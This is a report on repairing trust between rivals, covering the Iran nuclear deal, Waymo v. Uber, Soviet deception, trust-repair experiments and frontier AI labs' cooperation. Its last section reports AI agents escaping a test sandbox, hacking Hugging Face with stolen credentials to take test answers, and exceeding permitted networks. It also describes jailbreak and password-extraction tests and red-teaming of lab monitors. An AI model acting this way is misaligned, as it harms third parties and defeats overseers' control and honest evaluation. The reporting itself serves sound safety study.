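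Whether the exit was lawful depends on what kind of promise the United States had made. The agreement was a set of political commitments rather than a treaty, so American law allowed a president to abandon it. But the agreement had no withdrawal clause, and the United States did not use the dispute procedure it did have. According to Crisis Group, Iran's foreign minister called the withdrawal illegal, and the Arms Control Association describes the return of sanctions as a violation of the deal. Iran had been warned, however, in March 2015, when 47 Republican senators told its leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the agreement at will.

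Iran stayed within the main limits for a year while European governments tried to preserve its trade. They largely failed because many Western companies cancelled their plans rather than risk American penalties (Daily Sabah, *Iran sticks to nuclear deal, IAEA says amid sanctions*, 2018). In May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop meeting some of its commitments under the agreement. It exceeded the uranium limit that July and went further in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent typical of weapons. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

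In talks to revive the agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under a later president. President Biden's negotiators could not give one. If each presidential election carried a one in four chance that the winner would abandon an agreement, the agreement would have a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of surviving four elections, about as many as fall within 15 years. Even a partner that expected every president to be honest would have good reason to hesitate, particularly if it had to give up something hard to rebuild at the start. The partner would need less confidence in the next president if both sides received their benefits in small, matching steps.

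### The engineer who left Google

In 2013 Google's investment arm put about $258 million into the ride-hailing company Uber, and Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, joined Uber's board. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, later testified that the companies had been like "big brother and little brother" until they began to compete, according to InvestorPlace's *Waymo and Uber Settle Their Self-Driving Car Lawsuit*. In 2015 Uber started developing self-driving cars, which Google had been working on for years. Drummond left the board in 2016.

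By then Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's cars, had left too. He founded a self-driving truck company, Otto, which Uber bought in 2016 in a deal valued at $680 million. Google's car project became a separate company, Waymo, under the same parent, Alphabet. Waymo learned of a possible theft when a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board. The board was for lidar, the laser sensors that such cars use to detect their surroundings, and it resembled Waymo's own. Waymo then found that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files before he left, and it sued Uber in February 2017, about 14 months after the downloads.

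Insurance Journal's *Uber Agrees to Give Stock to Waymo to Settle Trade Secret Theft* (2018) describes Waymo's allegation that Levandowski had planned the theft with Uber in 2015. Kalanick denied knowing about it. Uber bought Otto even though investigators hired before the purchase had reported that Levandowski still had Google files after leaving Google. Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017 for refusing to cooperate with the case.

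Waymo's trade secrets trial against Uber began on February 5, 2018, and the companies settled before the fifth day of hearings (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit*). Uber gave Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, 0.34 percent of its shares, worth about $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's technology. Alphabet had at first wanted $1.86 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Waymo also dropped its demands for an independent monitor and a formal apology (ITPro, *Uber vs Waymo*).

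The settlement was probably modest because it was hard to show what Uber had done with the files. Pressman and Lashinsky (2018) doubted that Waymo could have proved that Uber used its technology, in *Data Sheet—The Most Stunning Thing About the Uber-Waymo Settlement*. A company can also blame a departing engineer in a way that a government cannot blame its own army. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a single internal document and received an 18-month sentence, but Trump pardoned him before he served it.

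In 2023 Waymo and Uber announced a partnership that would let Uber customers in Phoenix order a Waymo car through the app, and they later extended the service to Austin and Atlanta. Uber had sold its self-driving unit by then, so it no longer had a use for Waymo's secrets, and Waymo wanted Uber's customers. The deal could make sense even if neither company had forgiven the other. Alphabet also owned part of Uber throughout the lawsuit, which gave it a financial reason not to ruin the company.

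### Did the breach or the concealment do more harm?

| | Time before the injured side responded | How the injured side found out | What the accused party said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 15 years | A defector | Denied it, admitted it in 1992, later denied it again |
| Russian missile | Several years | US intelligence | Denied it |
| US exit from the Iran agreement | One year, by Iran's choice | A public announcement | Defended it openly |
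| Waymo's files | About 14 months | A misdirected email | Uber denied using them, and the engineer admitted taking one |

Concealment had a lasting effect in the Soviet case because it made honest evidence less convincing. Suppose an inspecting country thinks a rival is equally likely to have ended its secret program or kept it. A visit finds nothing suspicious 95 percent of the time if the program has ended and 20 percent if it continues. A clean visit raises the country's confidence that the program has ended from 50 to 83 percent. But if the rival is good at hiding evidence before visitors arrive, a visit might find nothing 80 percent of the time even when the program continues, and a clean visit would then raise confidence only to 54 percent.

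The cover stories of 1991 therefore hurt later Russian governments, whether or not they had ended the program. Kelly thought it remotely possible that Russia had stopped, but he saw no way for it to show this without giving a full account of its past work and access to the military laboratories. Iraq was in a similar position in 2003 after years of lying to UNSCOM. A prompt confession in 1990 would have been embarrassing, but it would have left Russia with fewer lies to explain.

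Concealing a violation also harms the other side directly by delaying its response. Western armies did not prepare for antibiotic-resistant plague because they did not know that Soviet scientists were developing it. Iran, by contrast, knew on the first day that the United States had left the nuclear deal and could choose its response.

The United States left the Iran agreement openly, but Iran still lost most of the trade it had been promised. It would have lost that trade even if Trump had slowly reimposed sanctions under a pretext instead of announcing the exit on television. The two kinds of betrayal also gave the injured sides different reasons for caution. After the Soviet deception, Western governments doubted Russian statements about laboratories they could not see. Iran had no need to doubt what American officials said about their current policy, but it could not count on that policy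 to last. Better inspection would help Western governments check Russian statements, but it would not assure Iran that the United States would keep to an agreement.

### Why other cooperation continued

The United States kept working with Russia on other dangers while Russia was misleading it about biological weapons. In June 1992, with the dispute unresolved, Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed the agreement that authorized the Nunn-Lugar program's work on Russian weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That month they also committed to concluding a ban on chemical weapons. The lab-to-lab program grew fastest between 1994 and 1997, while the talks on biological laboratories were failing.

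Congress barred aid for dismantling Russian weapons unless the president certified that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that the US government declined to give this assurance in April 2002, which held up the work. The penalty also hurt the United States, because it left Russian weapons in place for longer. The threat to withhold aid was therefore hard to believe, like a laboratory's threat to walk out of a joint project it needs.

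Keeping the disputes separate also had a drawback. Kelly writes that the biological weapons issue had to compete for attention with other Russian matters that seemed easier to resolve. The Russian officers who obstructed the visits could see that the rest of the relationship was continuing, so they had little reason to give way.

Joint declarations are weak evidence that trust survived. In October 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, the Russian, American and British foreign ministers still issued a joint statement with Hungary praising the Biological Weapons Convention, while Russia's military laboratories remained closed to outsiders. The New START inspections are better evidence, because each side kept admitting the other's officers to its missile bases. Those inspections also did not require anyone to believe Russia about the 9M729 missile.

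When the nuclear agreement failed, the United States and Iran had no other valuable arrangement with each other to protect. They had not had diplomatic relations since 1980, and American sanctions had long blocked most trade between them.

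## Can trust be repaired after a betrayal?

Waymo and Uber became partners five years after settling their lawsuit, while Western governments still doubt what Russia says about its military laboratories. Researchers define repair differently. Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022), in *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, count any rise in trust after a betrayal as repair, and call it complete only if trust returns to its earlier level. Rivals can often cooperate without complete repair. In the stag hunt described earlier, a laboratory has to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will cooperate before it does so itself. If a betrayal cuts its confidence from 90 to 40 percent, a recovery to 70 percent is enough for it to cooperate again.

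### Selfish acts and lies

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people play seven rounds of a money game. In each round a player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then chose how much to return. The partner, who was fictitious, returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Players saw the partner's choice even if they had kept their money.

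Before the first two rounds, half the players also received notes falsely promising to return $12. Before round 3, some players got a note promising $9 in every remaining round, some got an apology, some got both, and the rest got neither.

Players who had seen selfish behavior but no lies soon trusted the partner again. The promise sped this up, raising the share who passed their money in round 3 by 58 percentage points, but by round 6 players without a promise had nearly caught up. The apology made no significant difference. After lies, the promise raised the round 3 share by only about 7 points. Players who had received lies and no later message were still 36 points less likely to pass in round 6 than those whose partner had been selfish but silent.

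Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, a strong conclusion to draw from seven rounds. Their model implies that in the long run about 89 percent of players would pass after selfishness alone and 52 percent after selfishness with lies, but the difference has a standard error of 17 points. The lies had also persuaded more players to pass in the early rounds, so more of them got nothing back. Some of their later caution may have come from that loss rather than from the lies.

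The trust that did return was partly based on calculation. When the experimenters announced the last round, significantly fewer players passed money to their partner, even though the partner had just returned $9 four times in a row.

Some lies don't do this damage. *Prosocial Lies* found in four studies that lies told for someone else's benefit made people more willing to pass money, but rivals rarely lie to each other for that reason.

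### Apology or denial

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter mentioned a rumor that the applicant had understated a client's income in her last job, either deliberately or because she did not know the tax rules. The applicant either apologized and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. A second study, with 444 students, added an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent.

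The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | Her answer | No ruling | Ruled guilty | Ruled innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 4.56 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.22 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Cheated deliberately | Apology | 3.57 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Cheated deliberately | Denial | 4.45 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

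When there was no ruling on guilt, an apology repaired trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, and a denial worked better after a failure of integrity. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people expect even competent people to fail sometimes, so they treat one admitted mistake as weak evidence of incompetence. But most people assume that only a dishonest person cheats, so admitting to cheating once convinces them that the person is dishonest, while a denial leaves some doubt.

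A guilty applicant who denies cheating gains 0.88 points if nobody finds out and loses 1.25 if somebody does. Denial therefore helps her on average only if the chance of exposure is below about 41 percent, assuming the two groups of students are comparable. The students rated a guilty applicant's integrity about equally low whether she had lied or apologized, but they were much less willing to hire her if she had lied.

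Neither answer repaired trust completely. In a pilot study with 71 other students, willingness to hire fell from 4.84 to 2.00 after the accusation of deliberate cheating. In the main study, willingness to hire reached only 4.45 after a denial.

Later work mostly supports the pattern. In *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, Maliqi and Lalot (2025) showed a similar interview to 204 Swiss employees in a preregistered experiment. Apology again beat denial for a failure of competence, and the advantage lasted after the employees had learned something good about the applicant. *Denial and Empathy* reports that other studies have replicated the integrity result, and that one found silence also works poorly against an accusation of dishonesty. Much of this research comes from Kim and his co-authors, however, so the papers are not all independent tests.

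Compensation seems to have the same limits as an apology. In the first of two experiments in *Is Trust for Sale?*, it restored people's willingness to trust after a failure of competence but not after a failure of integrity. Paying back more than the loss helped no more than paying back the exact amount.

Fuoli notes in *Denial outperforms apology* that specialists in crisis communication have generally considered apology the best way to restore a company's image. But an apology may make people like a company more without making them willing to depend on it.

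### Why organizations need more than words

Unlike an applicant who cheated, the leaders of an organization may not know what their staff did or why, so they can apologize quickly and sincerely without fixing the cause. Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, therefore recommend acknowledging the failure at once but investigating before making a full apology. Early accounts of the 2005 fire at BP's refinery in Texas City blamed individual workers, but the official investigation also found poor maintenance, unclear responsibilities and lapses by management.

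Reforms follow the investigation, and a check on whether they have worked comes later. Gillespie and Dietz distinguish reforms that make another betrayal less likely (rules, monitoring and punishment) from those that show good character (compensation and kept commitments). They expect the first kind to matter more after a failure of integrity, because a dishonest organization can also behave well for a while. They also expect people to give an organization more credit for controls it adopts voluntarily, since one that obeys an outside regulator may only be avoiding a fine.

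These propositions concern employees' trust in their employer and are not results from new data, but two experiments reported in *A cognitive process model of trust repair* support part of the reasoning. In both, extensive apologies, compensation and structural changes worked by making another offense seem unlikely.

Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem (2015) are less confident in rules. Their paper, *Repairing trust in organizations and institutions*, cites evidence that rules repair trust after failures of competence but not of integrity, because people who intend to cheat can get around them. After a bribery scandal, the German company Siemens paid more than €1 billion in fines, replaced its chief executive and chairman, and promised $100 million over 15 years to groups that fight corruption. It also hired a co-founder of the anti-corruption group Transparency International as an adviser. Strict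 internal rules reassured outsiders but demotivated employees, who had less freedom in dealing with customers and suppliers. Siemens took so many steps together that it is hard to say which worked.

An investigation can also lower trust at first by uncovering more wrongdoing than people suspected. And it can produce a scapegoat, whose dismissal lets everyone else carry on as before.

For rivals, outside constraint can help whatever anyone thinks of the offender's character, because inspection reduces how much trust the injured side needs.

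### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside its territory could help guide a missile defense. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983).

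Soviet officials said that it was for tracking objects in space, but in an internal note of December 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna faced inland, contrary to the treaty, to watch for missiles from the northeast. George Washington University has published the note.

The Soviet government then tried to give up the radar without admitting wrongdoing. It halted construction in October 1987, and in July 1988 it offered to dismantle the station if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. Viktor Karpov, the diplomat who presented the offer, still denied any violation, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Weeks later, the United States said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone.

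American officials were more flexible in private. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a State Department memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, salvage what it could and join the United States in a statement on the treaty. But one ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become a matter of "face".

In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would take the station down without conditions. On October 23 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the station was an "open violation" of the treaty. Workers began dismantling it the following spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

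The admission ended a six-year argument about facts that both governments knew. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* pointed out that it also removed one of President Reagan's arguments for building missile defenses. Shevardnadze could be frank because the project had started under Brezhnev, who died in 1982. The demolition was probably more convincing than the speech, because the United States could watch it by satellite and a government that still meant to break the treaty would have wanted to keep such an expensive radar.

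Relations were improving anyway, partly because of Gorbachev's troop withdrawals. *Foundation for the Future*, a book on the ABM Treaty, reports that a long-range arms treaty was close to completion and that the debate over missile defense had cooled somewhat. The Soviet Union wanted the arms treaty, and the Americans had made it depend on the radar. The admission removed an obstacle to an agreement the two governments were already moving toward, but there is little sign that it created much trust by itself.

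The Soviet admission was also selective, since it covered a radar station that satellites could photograph while the government still hid work that they could not. Shevardnadze presented the admission as proof of a policy "not to conceal" mistakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. That same month, Pasechnik defected and told Britain about Biopreparat, whose purpose Gorbachev went on denying.

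Some Americans responded by asking for further admissions. In *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (1989), Richard Fisher of the Heritage Foundation wrote that Moscow should now admit to its long-standing work on missile defense. A government has less reason to confess if it expects demands for more confessions to follow.

### Is trust slow to build and quick to lose?

In a 1993 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked students how imaginary news reports about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it, a pattern he called the asymmetry principle.

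Later studies summarized by Maliqi and Lalot found that people also give more weight to news that fits what they already believe. In Poortinga and Pidgeon's (2004) research on genetically modified food, people's prior beliefs affected how much weight they gave to good and bad news. A trusted organization may therefore survive a bad report quite well, while a distrusted one gets little credit for a good one. Rivals usually start from distrust, so the asymmetry between good and bad news should be strong for them.

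One broken promise can outweigh many kept ones even when a rival is judged without bias. Suppose a trustworthy rival keeps 99 percent of its promises, and an untrustworthy one keeps 90 percent because it cheats only when it has a lot to gain. Each kept promise multiplies the odds that the rival is trustworthy by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A broken promise multiplies them by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. It therefore takes about 24 kept promises to make up for one broken one.

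How much a kept promise restores trust depends on the promise. Suppose keeping it requires such a sacrifice that an untrustworthy rival would do so only 20 percent of the time, while a trustworthy one almost always would. Keeping it then multiplies the odds that the rival is trustworthy by almost 5, and two such acts more than make up for the breach. Dismantling an expensive radar is closer to this kind of promise than sending another accurate report.

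The experiments do not support a general rule either. In the money game, trust recovered within a few rounds when the partner had not lied. In *Can You Put Humpty Together Again?*, Sharma describes the claim that broken trust can never be fully repaired as more philosophical than empirical.

But the money game made recovery easier than it usually is, as Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge, because players who refused to pass money still saw their partner behave well. Rivals who stop dealing with each other get much less of this evidence, so distrust can last because neither side takes the risk that would show it is out of date. A forgiving strategy like tit-for-two-tats helps by keeping the two sides dealing after a single lapse.

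### What has worked between rivals

| Step | Evidence between individuals | Evidence between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Apology or denial | Many experiments, with effects that depend on the offense | Almost none. Waymo dropped its demand for a formal apology and later worked with Uber anyway |
| Promise to change | Speeds recovery, but does little after lies | Weak. Russia's promises of 1992 about biological weapons did not restore trust |
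| Compensation | Helps after failures of competence | One unclear case, Uber's payment in shares |
| Admission and visible correction | Little direct evidence | Krasnoyarsk, with help from better relations |
| Outside access or constraint | Some support from experiments | Western-funded conversion of Biopreparat's laboratories |

President Yeltsin's admission about biological weapons in January 1992 achieved less than Shevardnadze's speech about the Krasnoyarsk radar little more than two years earlier. Relations with the West were warmer by 1992, so politics cannot easily explain the difference. Satellites could show workers taking the radar apart, but not what was happening inside the military laboratories, which stayed closed to Western experts. Western-funded conversion work restored confidence only in Biopreparat's civilian institutes.

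Sometimes the parties can work around a damaged relationship without repairing it. American pilots did this by reporting to NASA instead of the FAA, and Waymo and Uber may have done it once they were no longer both developing self-driving cars.

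## How have frontier AI labs cooperated with one another so far?

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have little of the shared history that American and Russian weapons scientists had built up by the mid-1990s. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, compete for the same customers, researchers and chips. Before 2026, their main joint efforts were an industry association and an exercise in which two of them tested each other's models. In 2026, after OpenAI's software agents broke into other companies' systems, the labs' leaders promised much more cooperation, and by early December they had carried out part of what they promised.

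### Early promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no product to sell, made the first notable promise to cooperate with a rival. It feared a final race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) in which nobody would have time for precautions. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building it first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

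In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and there is no public sign that it has ever found one that did. It gave up almost nothing by making the promise in 2018. It would have to act on it near the end of the race to AGI, when it would have the most to lose by helping a rival and few later dealings with its rivals to protect.

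In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders intended it to be one of several ways for companies to discuss AI safety and act on it, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. In October 2023 the Forum appointed its first director and announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* also describes a process it was developing for labs to tell one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities they had found in their models, along with any remedies.

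In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their safeguards, threats to their systems, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. The agreement took about a year and a half to reach. Members share this information in confidence, so outsiders know that the channel exists but not how often anyone uses it.

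### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public API that ordinary software developers use. Each company also relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, which would have blocked many of the test questions.

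Some of OpenAI's tests measured whether a model obeys its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. The testers put a password in the model's hidden instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all got perfect scores. In longer conversations where the user's requests conflicted with the developer's instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than OpenAI's other models.

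The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's trained safeguards, partly because the grading software made mistakes. In one scenario, Claude performed about as well as o3 after OpenAI accounted for these mistakes. On questions designed to test whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and got more answers wrong, though OpenAI had barred the models from looking anything up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it.

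Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with harmful projects, and abilities that could undermine human oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that the general chat models did worse, and that GPT-4.1 in particular was open to misuse. OpenAI accepted that its models had room for improvement and said it was already working on most of the weaknesses.

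The scores are a poor way to rank the two companies. OpenAI's testers had found the conflicting requests by attacking OpenAI's own models, and then sent them to Claude. Claude may have had other weaknesses that these requests did not reveal. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons for this reason, and because each company knew its own models much better than its rival's.

Neither company risked much commercially. In the steelmakers' terms, they were trading know-how with little exclusive value. The exercise covered only models already on sale, so neither company had to reveal its training methods, its unreleased models or the way its own staff used AI. The exercise did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, before the results came out. When OpenAI published Anthropic's criticisms, it could add that GPT-5 had already improved in several of the areas criticized.

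OpenAI and Anthropic did accept some embarrassment, since each let its main rival publish a list of its faults. They also published the results despite a commercial dispute in which Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude a few weeks earlier. That suggests the two companies could keep safety work separate from their other disputes, as the American and Soviet navies did, though most of the testing was probably finished by the time of the cutoff.

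### Who hears about an accident?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that write code and use software to carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. The agents had hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers, and Modal rents out computing power.

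*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. The agents ran on two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that OpenAI had kept for research. They found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own test until days later. Hugging Face therefore had no warning from OpenAI, and for several days it did not know that the attacker was an AI model. OpenAI afterward shut down the research model and encrypted it.

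Soon afterward, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several labs, reported another set of incidents. On August 3 it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had sometimes gone beyond the networks they had permission to attack in a hacking test begun nine days earlier. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved the other lab's models. OpenAI published these findings without naming the other lab. Because AISI tested both labs' models in the same exercise, it could see that they had the same problem, which neither lab could have learned from its own records.

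There is less evidence of labs warning one another directly. The FLARE-AI study of June 2026 found little sign that developers send competitors the reports they receive. This may be partly because the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange information privately, which makes such sharing hard to observe.

Labs have been more willing to publish incidents. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. (These are separate from the 19 events in the British test.) Every competitor can read a published case, including those outside the Forum, without any agreement between labs. But a competitor could have trained and released a new model with the same fault in the four or five months between most of these cases and mid-October.

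American antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on, which may make companies cautious about sharing information privately. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the proposal had become part of the annual defense bill by September. It also quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety. If he is right, antitrust law does not explain why the labs shared so little.

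### Calls for a slowdown

On June 4, 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a mechanism that would let labs and governments pause AI development together, according to Axios. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote that AI was already speeding up the development of AI. They thought models might soon be able to design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

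Anthropic did not offer to pause alone, arguing that this would only change who was in the lead. According to Quartz, its conditions for a credible pause were that several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stop under the same terms, and that each be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought checking would be harder than counting weapons, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use equipment with many other purposes. It promised to hold discussions with other companies, governments and researchers and to publish the results.

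The break-in persuaded employees of other labs to support the idea. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan points out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

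Most of the signatories could speak only for themselves, so the statement did not bind their employers. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped write it, so it was more than a staff protest. He also said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

The signatories wrote that competition was too intense for any lab to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. If it were a stag hunt instead, the labs would slow down once they were confident that their rivals were doing the same. But Anthropic wrote in June that a lab would have an enormous incentive to cheat quietly, because it could take the lead while the others paused. That concern is consistent with Anthropic's insistence on checking compliance.

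A lab can still delay a particular model. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI had no agreement with anyone to do so.

On September 12, a few days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for a slower pace. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because a group of agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.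 He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other labs, including Anthropic, and that every lab should act as if the break-in had happened to it. Nuclear utilities reasoned in much the same way after Three Mile Island.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
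2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought that some of this would need government support to be legal.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be hardest of all.

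Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed the same day that the industry should slow down and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei.

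The replies came quickly because they required little of the leaders. Some critics doubted Amodei's motives, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while its safety work continued. Musk was selling Anthropic a lot of computing capacity, which gave him a reason to stay on good terms with it. None of this means the leaders were insincere. However, the second and third steps remained proposals, and only the first gave outsiders something they could soon check.

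### Outside evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside an AI lab with access like an employee's. The evaluator gets a desk, a badge and a company laptop. Amodei compared this arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

The labs had given outsiders access before, for shorter periods and narrower tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes a pilot exercise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The four competitors thus shared information with METR that they did not share with one another. METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

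METR staff have also attacked the systems that labs use to monitor their own agents, in order to find weaknesses. METR lists a three-week test at Anthropic, published in March 2026, that found several new ones. In October it published a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one employee of the research group Redwood Research also found new weaknesses.

An evaluator that works for several rivals holds secrets belonging to all of them, so its security matters. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of the passwords it used to access public models and had later probed its public systems. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

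Other outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers come from models that a lab uses only internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use, which outsiders cannot check by testing the model alone. Apollo, which specializes in tests for scheming, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator itself. But the incident supports its argument, since one of the two models involved was never meant for release.

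Soon after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every frontier lab to admit several evaluators with different expertise. The evaluators should have full control over what they write, and should disclose their methods and how much access they had. No lab should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators should test specific claims a lab makes about its safety, and warns that embedding may achieve little if labs ignore the findings when they make decisions.

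President Trump had called the warnings about AI a hoax in mid-September, but on September 29 he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding.

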